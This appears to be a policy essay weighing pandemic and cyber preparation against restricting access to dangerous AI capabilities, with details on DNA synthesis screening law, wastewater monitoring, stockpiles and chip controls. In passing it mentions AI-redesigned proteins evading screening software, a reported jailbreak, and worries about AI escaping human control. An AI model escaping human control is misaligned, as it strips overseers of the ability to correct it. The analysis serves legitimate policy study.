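Biological defences usually take longer to put in place than software repairs, and several of them have to exist before an outbreak starts. A company can fix a browser once and send the fix to every user overnight. For a vaccine, researchers have to test it on volunteers, factories have to make the doses, and nurses have to give them to one person at a time. Regulators also need evidence of safety first, because a doctor cannot withdraw an injection the way a company can withdraw a bad update.

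Cleaning up afterwards is also slow and expensive. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. About 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

The attacker also has more to do, because he has to obtain materials and equipment and then succeed at laboratory work. In the 2025 trial, AI did not clearly help novices finish that work. AI is taking over some of the earlier steps. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect only bacteria. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks also connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, though people still had to keep it running. The remaining physical steps give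 defenders places to intervene that they don't have in software. Of these, governments have worked longest on the purchase of DNA.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. In synthesis screening, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fulfils, delays or refuses the order. Screening is a form of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, and it works in both of the ways they describe. Refusing an order denies the attacker a resource, and reporting it to the police raises his risk of punishment.

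Screening is cheap compared with most biological defences. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points to the low-cost screening tools available in an American market worth $1.6 billion in 2024. Staff still have to examine the orders the software flags. According to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, the main economic problem is that companies pay for screening while society as a whole gets the benefit. A careful company can therefore lose business to a careless one, and voluntary screening may weaken over time.

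For more than a decade, the US government relied on DNA suppliers to screen sequences voluntarily. It first published guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that required recipients of federal research funding to use suppliers that screen. Suppliers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, from April 26, 2025, and sequences of at least 50 from October 13, 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On May 5, 2025, nine days after the first date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the Biden administration's framework within 90 days.

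The new policy took 18 months. The White House issued it on November 5, 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the second stage of the old framework was due. Toner had cited the Biden-era screening rules as a model for what governments should expand during the buffer, but the United States spent much of the following year and a half replacing them.

The replacement policy is stricter, however. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the standards agency NIST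 has verified. NIST will also test suppliers with simulated suspicious orders. An institution that violates the policy can immediately lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who objects that many older machines remain in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines.

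Privately funded buyers are the largest gap inside the United States. They carry out an estimated 25% of the country's research on human pathogens. Trump's 2025 order aimed to include them, but the final policy only encourages suppliers to screen their orders. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close this gap. In June 2026 scientists, former officials and the heads of several AI companies signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calling for mandatory screening. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in 2027 that would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules, which would arrive in early 2028. Another weakness is that NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time.

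Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, has a wider scope but less force, because suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it. It applies to all suppliers and users, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* explains. Suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months. For some sequences, they should also ask for proof that the customer may legally have them.

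The European Commission found that national screening rules in the EU diverge or don't exist. Its Biotech Act, proposed on December 16, 2025, would create common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop equipment, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. PharmaSource's *The European Biotech Act Explained* forecast that the Parliament and the Council would adopt it in late 2026 or 2027, and that its duties would apply only after that.

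Elsewhere, screening is limited. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. In many poorer countries, the government has never considered the issue. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. About 34% of suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of US-China AI talks.

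Experts disagree about how much it helps if only some DNA suppliers screen. ChinaTalk warns that one careless supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* (2026) argues that screening by roughly 80% of suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk, as long as attackers cannot tell which ones screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets that coverage as a goal for 2030, along with a 90% success rate at recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. All three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that runs a DNA security programme.

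If both goals were met independently, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) that the supplier recognised his order. If he knew which suppliers didn't screen, the chance would be zero. The argument for 80% therefore depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. A certification scheme makes this harder to keep secret, because researchers need to know which suppliers they may use.

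Screening also needs constant updates. In October 2025 a study in *Science* showed that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade suppliers' screening software in computer tests, although the researchers did not show that the proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the study was published. Monrad and colleagues now think that screening only long sequences is not enough by itself, and that AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate without further fixes. They would give screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable. Gronvall adds that people can modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Screening is worth extending because it is cheap and blocks many routes to misuse, but other defences have to work when it fails.

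### Noticing an outbreak sooner

Doctors may take weeks to recognise a new disease, especially if its early symptoms resemble flu. Infected people often shed traces of a virus into sewage before doctors diagnose them, so laboratories can look for it there. Most wastewater programmes test for a list of known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for, including an engineered one. But a new virus makes up a tiny part of that material, so detecting it early takes a great deal of sequencing.

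Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, a warning ten days sooner lets officials act when a quarter as many people are infected. The gain disappears if they spend those ten days deciding what the signal means, so a detection system needs a plan for confirming an alarm and responding to it.

A country that already collects sewage samples could probably add sequencing at its main sites within a year. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up a national wastewater monitoring system in September 2020, and it grew to cover sites in every state. It cost about $125 million a year, and the Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut that to about $25 million. The EU, by contrast, now requires member countries to set up systems for monitoring public health through sewage. The requirement is part of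 its revised wastewater directive, which took effect in January 2025 and must be written into national law by July 2027.

### Masks and clean air

A respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters out fine particles, works much the same against every airborne pathogen, so governments can buy respirators before they know what the threat is. In early 2020 the US stockpile held about 12 million disposable N95 respirators and 30 million surgical masks, roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Buying late is expensive. Britain's health department bought £12.1 billion of protective equipment in its 2020–21 financial year and wrote off £8.7 billion of that, more than half of it because prices later fell.

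Reusable respirators suit a stockpile better than disposable ones because a worker can use the same one for months by changing its filters. At an assumed price of $30 each, one for each of 30 million essential workers would cost $900 million before filters, storage and fitting. The entire US stockpile, which also holds medicines and vaccines, received about $980 million in 2024. Buying that many respirators before a pandemic might take six to eighteen months, but it could take much longer during one, since every country would be ordering at once and many would ban exports.

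Cleaner indoor air protects people without any effort on their part. Ventilation and filters remove infectious particles, and ultraviolet light can inactivate them. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of particles is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which the system clears them. Raising that rate from two air changes an hour to six cuts the dose a person inhales by about two thirds. The CDC recommends at least five air changes an hour where possible.

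Portable filters can reach hospitals and care homes within months, but refitting a country's ventilation takes decades because owners rarely rebuild. Installing the equipment during construction is much cheaper than adding it later. Morawska and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 that protection against airborne infection would add less than 1% to the construction cost of a typical building. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, but it binds builders only where a local code or a contract adopts it.

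### Drugs and vaccines

Most antiviral drugs work against one virus or a few close relatives. A broad-spectrum drug would act against a whole family of viruses or several families, so a government could stockpile it before an outbreak. Developing a new drug from scratch usually takes around ten years. Pfizer's Covid-19 pill Paxlovid took less than two, but its chemists started from a compound the company had made for the SARS outbreak of 2003. The US government paid $5.3 billion for the first ten million courses.

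Few companies will develop a drug for an outbreak that may never happen, so this work depends on public money. In 2021 the United States announced a $3.2 billion programme to develop antivirals for Covid-19 and other viruses with pandemic potential. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health ended funding for the research centres looking for such drugs, on the grounds that the pandemic was over.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 endorsed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For Covid-19, the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine came 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Designing a vaccine took days, and the first volunteer received a dose on day 65. Most of the remaining time went into trials, which had to wait for enough participants to catch the disease.

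The mission's supporters want to do as much as possible in advance. Researchers would develop and test a prototype vaccine for each important family of viruses, so that they could make a vaccine against a new member of the family by changing a known design. Hospitals would have trial plans ready, regulators would agree beforehand on what evidence they need, and factories would keep spare capacity. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), the international fund that proposed the target, drew up a $3.5 billion plan for 2022 to 2026. The United States has withdrawn part of its support for mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest to develop. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

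A vaccine protects people only once they receive it. In July 2021, seven months after the first authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine, only about 1% of people in low-income countries had received a dose. Faster development helps them little unless manufacturing and delivery also speed up.

### What fits into six months, two years or five

The table compares the measures with three possible lengths of the buffer. Six months is close to the open-weight lag measured for cyberattack skills, so it is a reasonable guess for how long defenders have if they wait until a closed model has the capability. They get the longer periods only if they forecast the capability early. The US screening figure is the actual time from Trump's order to the policy taking full effect. The other figures are rough estimates based on the precedents above and assume that money is available on the first day.

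| Measure | Lead time | Six months | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable air filters in hospitals and care homes | 3 to 12 months | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Sequencing at existing wastewater sites | 6 to 12 months | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Reusable respirators for essential workers | 6 to 18 months | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| National rule on DNA screening | 29 months in the US | No | No | Yes |
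| Prototype vaccines, trial networks and spare factories | 5 years or more | No | Partly | Mostly |
| New broad-spectrum drug | About 10 years | No | No | Only from an existing candidate |
| Better ventilation in most buildings | Decades | No | No | New buildings only |

Governments can finish the first three measures after a clear warning if they already have suppliers and a plan. The work is mostly buying products already in production or adding equipment to an existing system.

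Vaccine factories, trial networks, promising drugs and well-ventilated buildings must exist before dangerous AI capabilities become widely available. If that is only two years away, it is already too late to count on having most of them ready in time. Starting now is still worthwhile because the danger will continue after that point, and a factory that opens three years late can help against every later outbreak.

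Screening is being adopted slowly mainly because of politics, since the software exists and many large suppliers already use it. The United States lost time by writing a policy, discarding it and writing another. Legislators can save a year or more by agreeing on the text of a law before a warning makes it urgent.

### Attacks that would outrun every measure

Even a perfectly executed 100 Days Mission could be too slow by itself. If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, so a hundred infections would become about a hundred million. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but a very large number could still fall ill before the first dose. Several outbreaks at once could use up stockpiles meant for one. If the pathogen does not spread between people, as with the anthrax letters, most victims may be infected before anyone knows of an attack.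 An attack on crops or livestock would bypass nearly all of these defences. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent enormous damage.

However, the measures can be combined. Suppose respirators, cleaner air and early restrictions lengthen the doubling time from five days to 20. Infections then double only five times in 100 days, and the hundred cases become 3,200. The quick, general measures slow the outbreak until the specialised ones are ready. This helps only if people have the equipment at the start, because growth in the first weeks determines how many patients there are later.

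General pandemic defences would be useful even if no one ever misused AI. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital readiness whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. A mathematical model by Barnsley and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024, suggests that meeting the 100-day target for Covid-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. A natural pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 would justify that expense many times over. Cleaner air also reduces ordinary flu every winter.

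These benefits do not support every measure equally. A drug that works against only one rare pathogen does little in other outbreaks, and DNA screening does not help against natural ones. The case for screening therefore has to rest on the risk of deliberate or careless misuse and the low cost of making such misuse harder.

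## Does preparation or restricting access protect better?

Over a decade, preparation probably prevents more harm from misuse by small groups than restricting access does, because defences, unlike restrictions, keep working after the capability has spread. Restricting access works sooner and needs fewer people to act, so it is most useful while defences are unfinished or when an attack has no good defence. The main disputes are about how long a restriction can last and how much defenders can achieve in the meantime.

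### The argument for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Most of their paper is about rivalry between powerful states, but they propose nonproliferation to deal with terrorists and small hostile states, which they call rogue actors. Their argument for nonproliferation rests on five premises.

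1. AI lowers the skill that a mass attack requires. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured over 5,000. A similar group with AI's help could do much more.
2. The harm can far exceed the attacker's resources. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can become a pandemic. A cyberattack on a power grid can destroy equipment that takes years to replace.
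3. Attack is easier than defence in both fields. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens. Operators of power and water systems may leave flaws unrepaired for years because they can't stop the machinery, the software's developer has closed, or other old programs depend on the flawed version.
4. Governments can deter other governments, but rogue actors are less predictable, so governments have to limit what they can do.
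5. AI depends on something governments can control. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and the computing power used to train a model has a correlation of over 95% with its scores on standard tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments should let a technology spread if it favours defence, and limit it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They propose three kinds of limits.

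The first is chip tracking. Sellers of the best AI chips would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the owner had declared. New firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could use signal delays to determine which country a chip is in and shut it down if it is in the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it.

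Companies would protect model weights by limiting access to staff who need it and vetting employees more thoroughly. These measures are meant to stop both well-funded terrorists and employees who want to release the weights for ideological reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider protection against the most capable states implausible, partly because it would drive out the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies. They worry more about public release, and want an international ban on publishing the weights of models as skilled as expert virologists. In a Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said that biological skills would be very risky if rogue actors had them but less interesting to a superpower. If he is right, rival governments could agree to such a ban without giving up much.

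Developers would train the models they sell to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter questions and answers, and check customers' identities so that legitimate virologists could still use the models. Governments would test these safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause serious harm. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing would suit AI, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They describe their whole programme as medium control, between no restrictions and a pause in AI development.

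### What falling costs do to the controls

Toner does not dispute the danger, but she objects that as the cost of a given level of capability falls, a government has to watch more and more people to contain it. She uses uranium as an illustration.

Suppose the first model that can help a novice attack a power grid takes 100,000 chips to train, and the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, the best-documented rate for training costs. At first, inspectors only have to watch a handful of data centres. After four years they have to watch everyone who owns about 1,200 chips or more, and after nine years everyone who owns five or more. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping somebody from running eight graphics processors in a basement. The controls fail even sooner if somebody publishes the model's weights.

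Models trained with more computing power tend to score higher on tests, but the computing power needed for any given score can still fall steadily, so the correlation does not answer this objection. Chip tracking can therefore help governments identify who is working at the frontier long after it has stopped limiting who can attack a power grid. Toner supports some of the same controls as a way to identify frontier developers.

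The comparison with uranium has other weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese firms have good reason to build their own. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) describes how Huawei responded to the controls by connecting hundreds of weaker chips into one system. That system outperformed Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, when running a large DeepSeek model. Chip tracking can also miss dangerous models that need little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (2026) discusses testing models' capabilities instead of inferring their danger from computing power.

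AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons are unusual because even an old, crude one transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. That is true of economic and military power but not of misuse, because an old model may be good enough to cause harm. Dangerous AI capabilities are like nuclear weapons in this respect, and this makes them harder to contain.

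The safeguards on commercial models are also uneven. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy, describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism that compares which requests the major closed and open models fulfil and how much they would help an operation. The first pilot's results were poor. Developers can improve safeguards from one release to the next. Educated Guesswork's *ai security policy* rates safeguards as modestly effective for models that a company hosts, and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models.

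Hendrycks and colleagues might reply that they never promised perfect control and that several imperfect barriers can compensate for each other's failures. The barriers do stop people who lack money, skill or patience, and even a year's delay is useful. But if a developer abroad publishes an equivalent model, attackers can use it however well an American company guards its weights or filters its customers' requests, and tracking chips helps only if the attackers don't already have any. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a call to action on AI threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes it to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking skills from people who would misuse them.

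### The argument for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject nonproliferation more firmly than Toner does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University who expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, and they sort the available measures into four groups:

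- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the knowledge that good policy requires, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts in government;
- preparing for identified dangers with early warning systems, better defences, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI;
- spreading control through open models, competition between developers, and several regulators instead of one.

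Measures in the first three groups are useful however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that measures in the last group could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation for three reasons. It is hard to enforce, because the knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. It concentrates the market in a few companies, so one flaw in a popular model affects every product built on it. It also restricts people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as illegitimate in a liberal democracy.

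The last objection weakens as evidence accumulates, because a restriction based on measured hacking skill is easier to justify to sceptics than one based on a hypothetical one. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks dismisses most fears of this kind but has conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos are "more on the real side".

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted much of their view of AI's economic effects but thought its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on an anticipated harm before anyone has demonstrated it, burdens people not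 directly responsible for the harm, and relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be.

By this test, asking companies to voluntarily let the government evaluate models before release is a mild measure. The June 12 export-control order, issued after the essay, was much more extreme. The Commerce Department imposed it by letter in response to a reported jailbreak, not an attack, and it cut off Anthropic's customers.

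Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. A government that wants to contain a capability for years will have to control open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movements of researchers. It will face the same demand with the next powerful digital technology. They cite two earlier restrictions that went too far. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made any distribution of bomb-making instructions on the internet a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations removed most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

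These precedents do not settle the question, because bomb-making instructions and encryption never gave one person the means to start a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention that Americans accepted wider government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Past decisions about controls seem to have depended on how bad the harm could be and whether the controls could work.

The deepest disagreement is about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan point to automatic testing tools, which for years have found software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more because they had money and better access to their own code. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case that AI favours attackers on old infrastructure, and make a partial exception for frequently updated products such as the Chrome browser. Kapoor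 and Narayanan also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. In Project Glasswing, the partners found flaws much faster than people could fix them, which is consistent with both accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance as uncertain and the evidence as limited.

### If progress is too fast, or no defence exists

A defence that takes three years to build will come too late if the capability it guards against spreads in six months. CyberScoop calls investment in defence the only long-term solution but adds that defensive work has not kept up with AI.

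However, a late defence still protects people against later attacks. Fast progress also undermines restriction, because rivals catch up sooner, which shortens each delay, and officials have to decide on a new restriction for every jump in capability. Slower AI development would help with both problems, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the leading companies acknowledge none of them can slow the field alone. The objection is a good reason to begin with general measures such as backups and respirators.

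Other attacks may have no good defence, however long defenders have to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to shoot down nuclear missiles that never produced a reliable defence despite heavy spending. They also mention mirror bacteria, which scientists might one day build from mirror-image molecules and which human immune systems might fail to stop. An attacker would need only one such weapon to work, so defenders would need protection against all of them. If a developer had already published a model's weights, nobody could withdraw them after the defences failed.

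The best reply is that defenders can intervene before the weapon exists. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. But such controls may have the problem Toner found in nonproliferation. If AI makes the weapon itself cheaper and easier to build, inspectors will have to watch more laboratories and more ordinary supplies, until the checks are as intrusive as monitoring computers. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for weapons of this kind. A delay of a few months is valuable when nothing else protects people, though it doesn't protect them once it ends.

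Several threats could also arrive together, and responding to them would take the same money and officials. A hospital that is restoring its records after a cyberattack will struggle to treat patients in a pandemic. Restriction has an advantage here, because a company that withholds a model withholds both its hacking and biological skills. That advantage disappears when a rival publishes an equivalent model, because every threat then becomes more serious at once. Preparation depends less on any one decision. Toner notes that local governments, start-ups and individuals can all contribute without an international agreement, and network engineers and vaccine researchers can work in parallel if someone funds both.

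### If nobody pays, or the buffer becomes an excuse

In practice, the weakest point of preparation is funding. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many separate organisations to act on warnings. American government has become bad at all of this. But a president acting alone can quickly restrict a company, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the company that created the risk. The 2025 cuts to vaccine research fit this explanation.

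Restricting access can set back preparation. The Stimson Center warns that focusing on keeping models away from bad actors may divert money and political attention from repairing computer systems. A lack of preparation can also lead to harsher restrictions. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a government without prepared defences or civilian experts will fall back on a crackdown when frightened, probably led by security agencies that prefer secrecy. After Mythos, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, proposed that developers be required to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines.

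Supporters of preparation can reply that restriction also takes a lot of money and effort. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and sometimes military force. A legislature can also fund defences one at a time. Nouri proposes funding AI systems built specifically to detect attacks, having public bodies test them, and giving small utilities and school systems instructions they can follow. He cites a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems automatically found and repaired software flaws. But nobody has shown that governments will fund enough of this work in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

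Finally, a developer could use the idea of a buffer to excuse a reckless release, by saying that society had received fair warning or that somebody else would soon have released a similar model anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on governing open models, argues that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern advanced AI and cannot replace them. Toner likewise writes that anyone who concludes from her essay that there is plenty of time has misunderstood it.

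The concept of a buffer can also count against a developer that wants to publish its model's weights, because publishing them ends the buffer. The developer should therefore have to show that the necessary defences are already in place. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the US government to prepare tests for open models that assume users will remove the safeguards. A regulator could use those tests and a list of unfinished defences to explain why a developer should delay release, and ask for the delay only for a limited time. This works only if a government can make the developer comply, and foreign developers may refuse.

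### Ten years from the first warning

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much loss each approach could prevent in the ten years after the first clear warning of a dangerous capability. Without either approach, the capability becomes widely available after six months and then causes 1 unit of loss a year. Preparation begins at the warning, takes three years, and halves the losses after that. Restriction delays wide availability by one year.

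| Policy | Loss in years 1 to 3 | Loss in years 4 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| One-year delay | 1.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Preparation | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Both | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Preparation saves 3.5 units and the delay saves 1. A restriction alone would have to last three and a half years to save as much as preparation. By comparison, withholding Mythos Preview delayed attackers who rely on commercial products by at least four months.

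Each year of delay prevents 1 unit of harm while preparation is incomplete and 0.5 units afterwards. Restricting the capability until the defences were ready would reduce total harm from 6 units to 3.5. Each further year would burden developers and users as much as before but prevent only half as much harm.

The ranking is fairly robust. If only one number changes at a time, preparation still saves more than a one-year delay with any cut in later losses above a seventh, or any completion time within eight years. If preparation might not be funded, it still saves more on average when the chance that it happens is above about 29%.

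The ranking is more sensitive to the length of the period considered. Over five years the two approaches save the same amount, and over four years the delay saves twice as much. This may explain part of the dispute, because a defence that takes three years is of little use to someone who expects the world to be unrecognisable in four. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation expect very fast progress and worry at least as much about AI escaping human control.

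Delay also compares better with preparation when several threats arrive at once. Suppose three such capabilities arrive together and a country can prepare for only one at a time. It finishes in years 3, 6 and 9, which saves 6 units in total. Delaying all three capabilities by a year saves 3 units. Preparation still saves twice as much as delay, down from three and a half times as much.

The calculation's most important omission is that restricting access can also keep tools from defenders. It assumes that preparation takes three years with or without the restriction. If defenders need the restricted model and finish a year late without it, the total with both policies rises from 5 to 5.5. If they finish two years late, it rises to 6, and the restriction has no benefit. Commey's model covers this problem in more detail, and defender-first access is meant to avoid it.

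The calculation also leaves out what the two policies cost and what ordinary users lose while they wait for a model. It spreads the loss evenly, although most of the real loss might come from one disaster. It counts unfinished defences as giving no protection, although a half-completed programme of repairs protects some people. It assumes the yearly loss is the same under every policy. If confidence in the defences led developers to release models so carelessly that the yearly loss rose by more than 58%, preparation would leave people worse off than doing nothing.

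Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities and losses. They recommend policies that remain useful when their assumptions turn out to be wrong. The totals above should not be used as predictions, but the way the ranking changes with the assumptions shows that a planner most needs to know how long the danger will last and whether restriction slows the defenders.

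### Different strengths, and a shared interest in short delays

| | Restricting access | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Weakens as the capability gets cheaper, and ends when somebody publishes an equivalent model | Lasts as long as people maintain it and update it against new attacks |
| Cost | Cheap for governments at first; developers, users and excluded defenders bear most of it | Expensive for the public, especially in biology, but often useful without AI misuse |
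| Enforceability | Easy while a few companies hold the capability, and very hard once foreign developers publish it | Needs no consent from attackers or rival states, but thousands of organisations must do the work |
| Civil liberties | Can grow from rules for a few companies into surveillance of ordinary computer owners | Mostly mild, though DNA screening means checks on innocent customers |
| Dependence on forecasts | Can wait until tests show that a model is dangerous | Slow projects need a forecast years ahead, while general measures need very little |

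Restricting access depends less on forecasts than preparation does. A company can decide not to release a model after building and testing it, but a vaccine factory has to be under construction by then. Delaying release is therefore most useful when a model's capabilities are unexpected, because it gives defenders some of the time that a better forecast would have given them.

The two camps disagree less about short delays than their general arguments suggest. Toner favours the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for a time. When she questions supporters of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can adapt, which is close to her own view. Kapoor and Narayanan think that well-run evaluations before release could give defenders more time, and that limits on access might help in the short run. AI Frontiers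 similarly argues that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that the country must decide how to use that time.

Many people who favour safeguards also want preparation. Leicht and Phillips-Robins support government review of models but say that biological threats also require DNA screening, disease monitoring and stockpiles. Goemans and colleagues recommend resilience in case other controls prove inadequate or take too long to mature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made resilience a separate research priority because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

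Both sides support some of the same measures. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI safeguards modelled on DNA screening, while Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, lists screening among the defences that society should build. Screening limits access to a physical material rather than to the AI model, so it can still work after the model has spread.

The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when the delay ends. Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, would let the capability spread and rely on whatever defences exist by then. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the most dangerous models restricted, especially those with the skills of an expert virologist. Their position is easier to defend in biology than in software, because vaccines take years to develop and some pathogens may never have one. But unless every capable developer adopts the restrictions, they too will only delay the spread.
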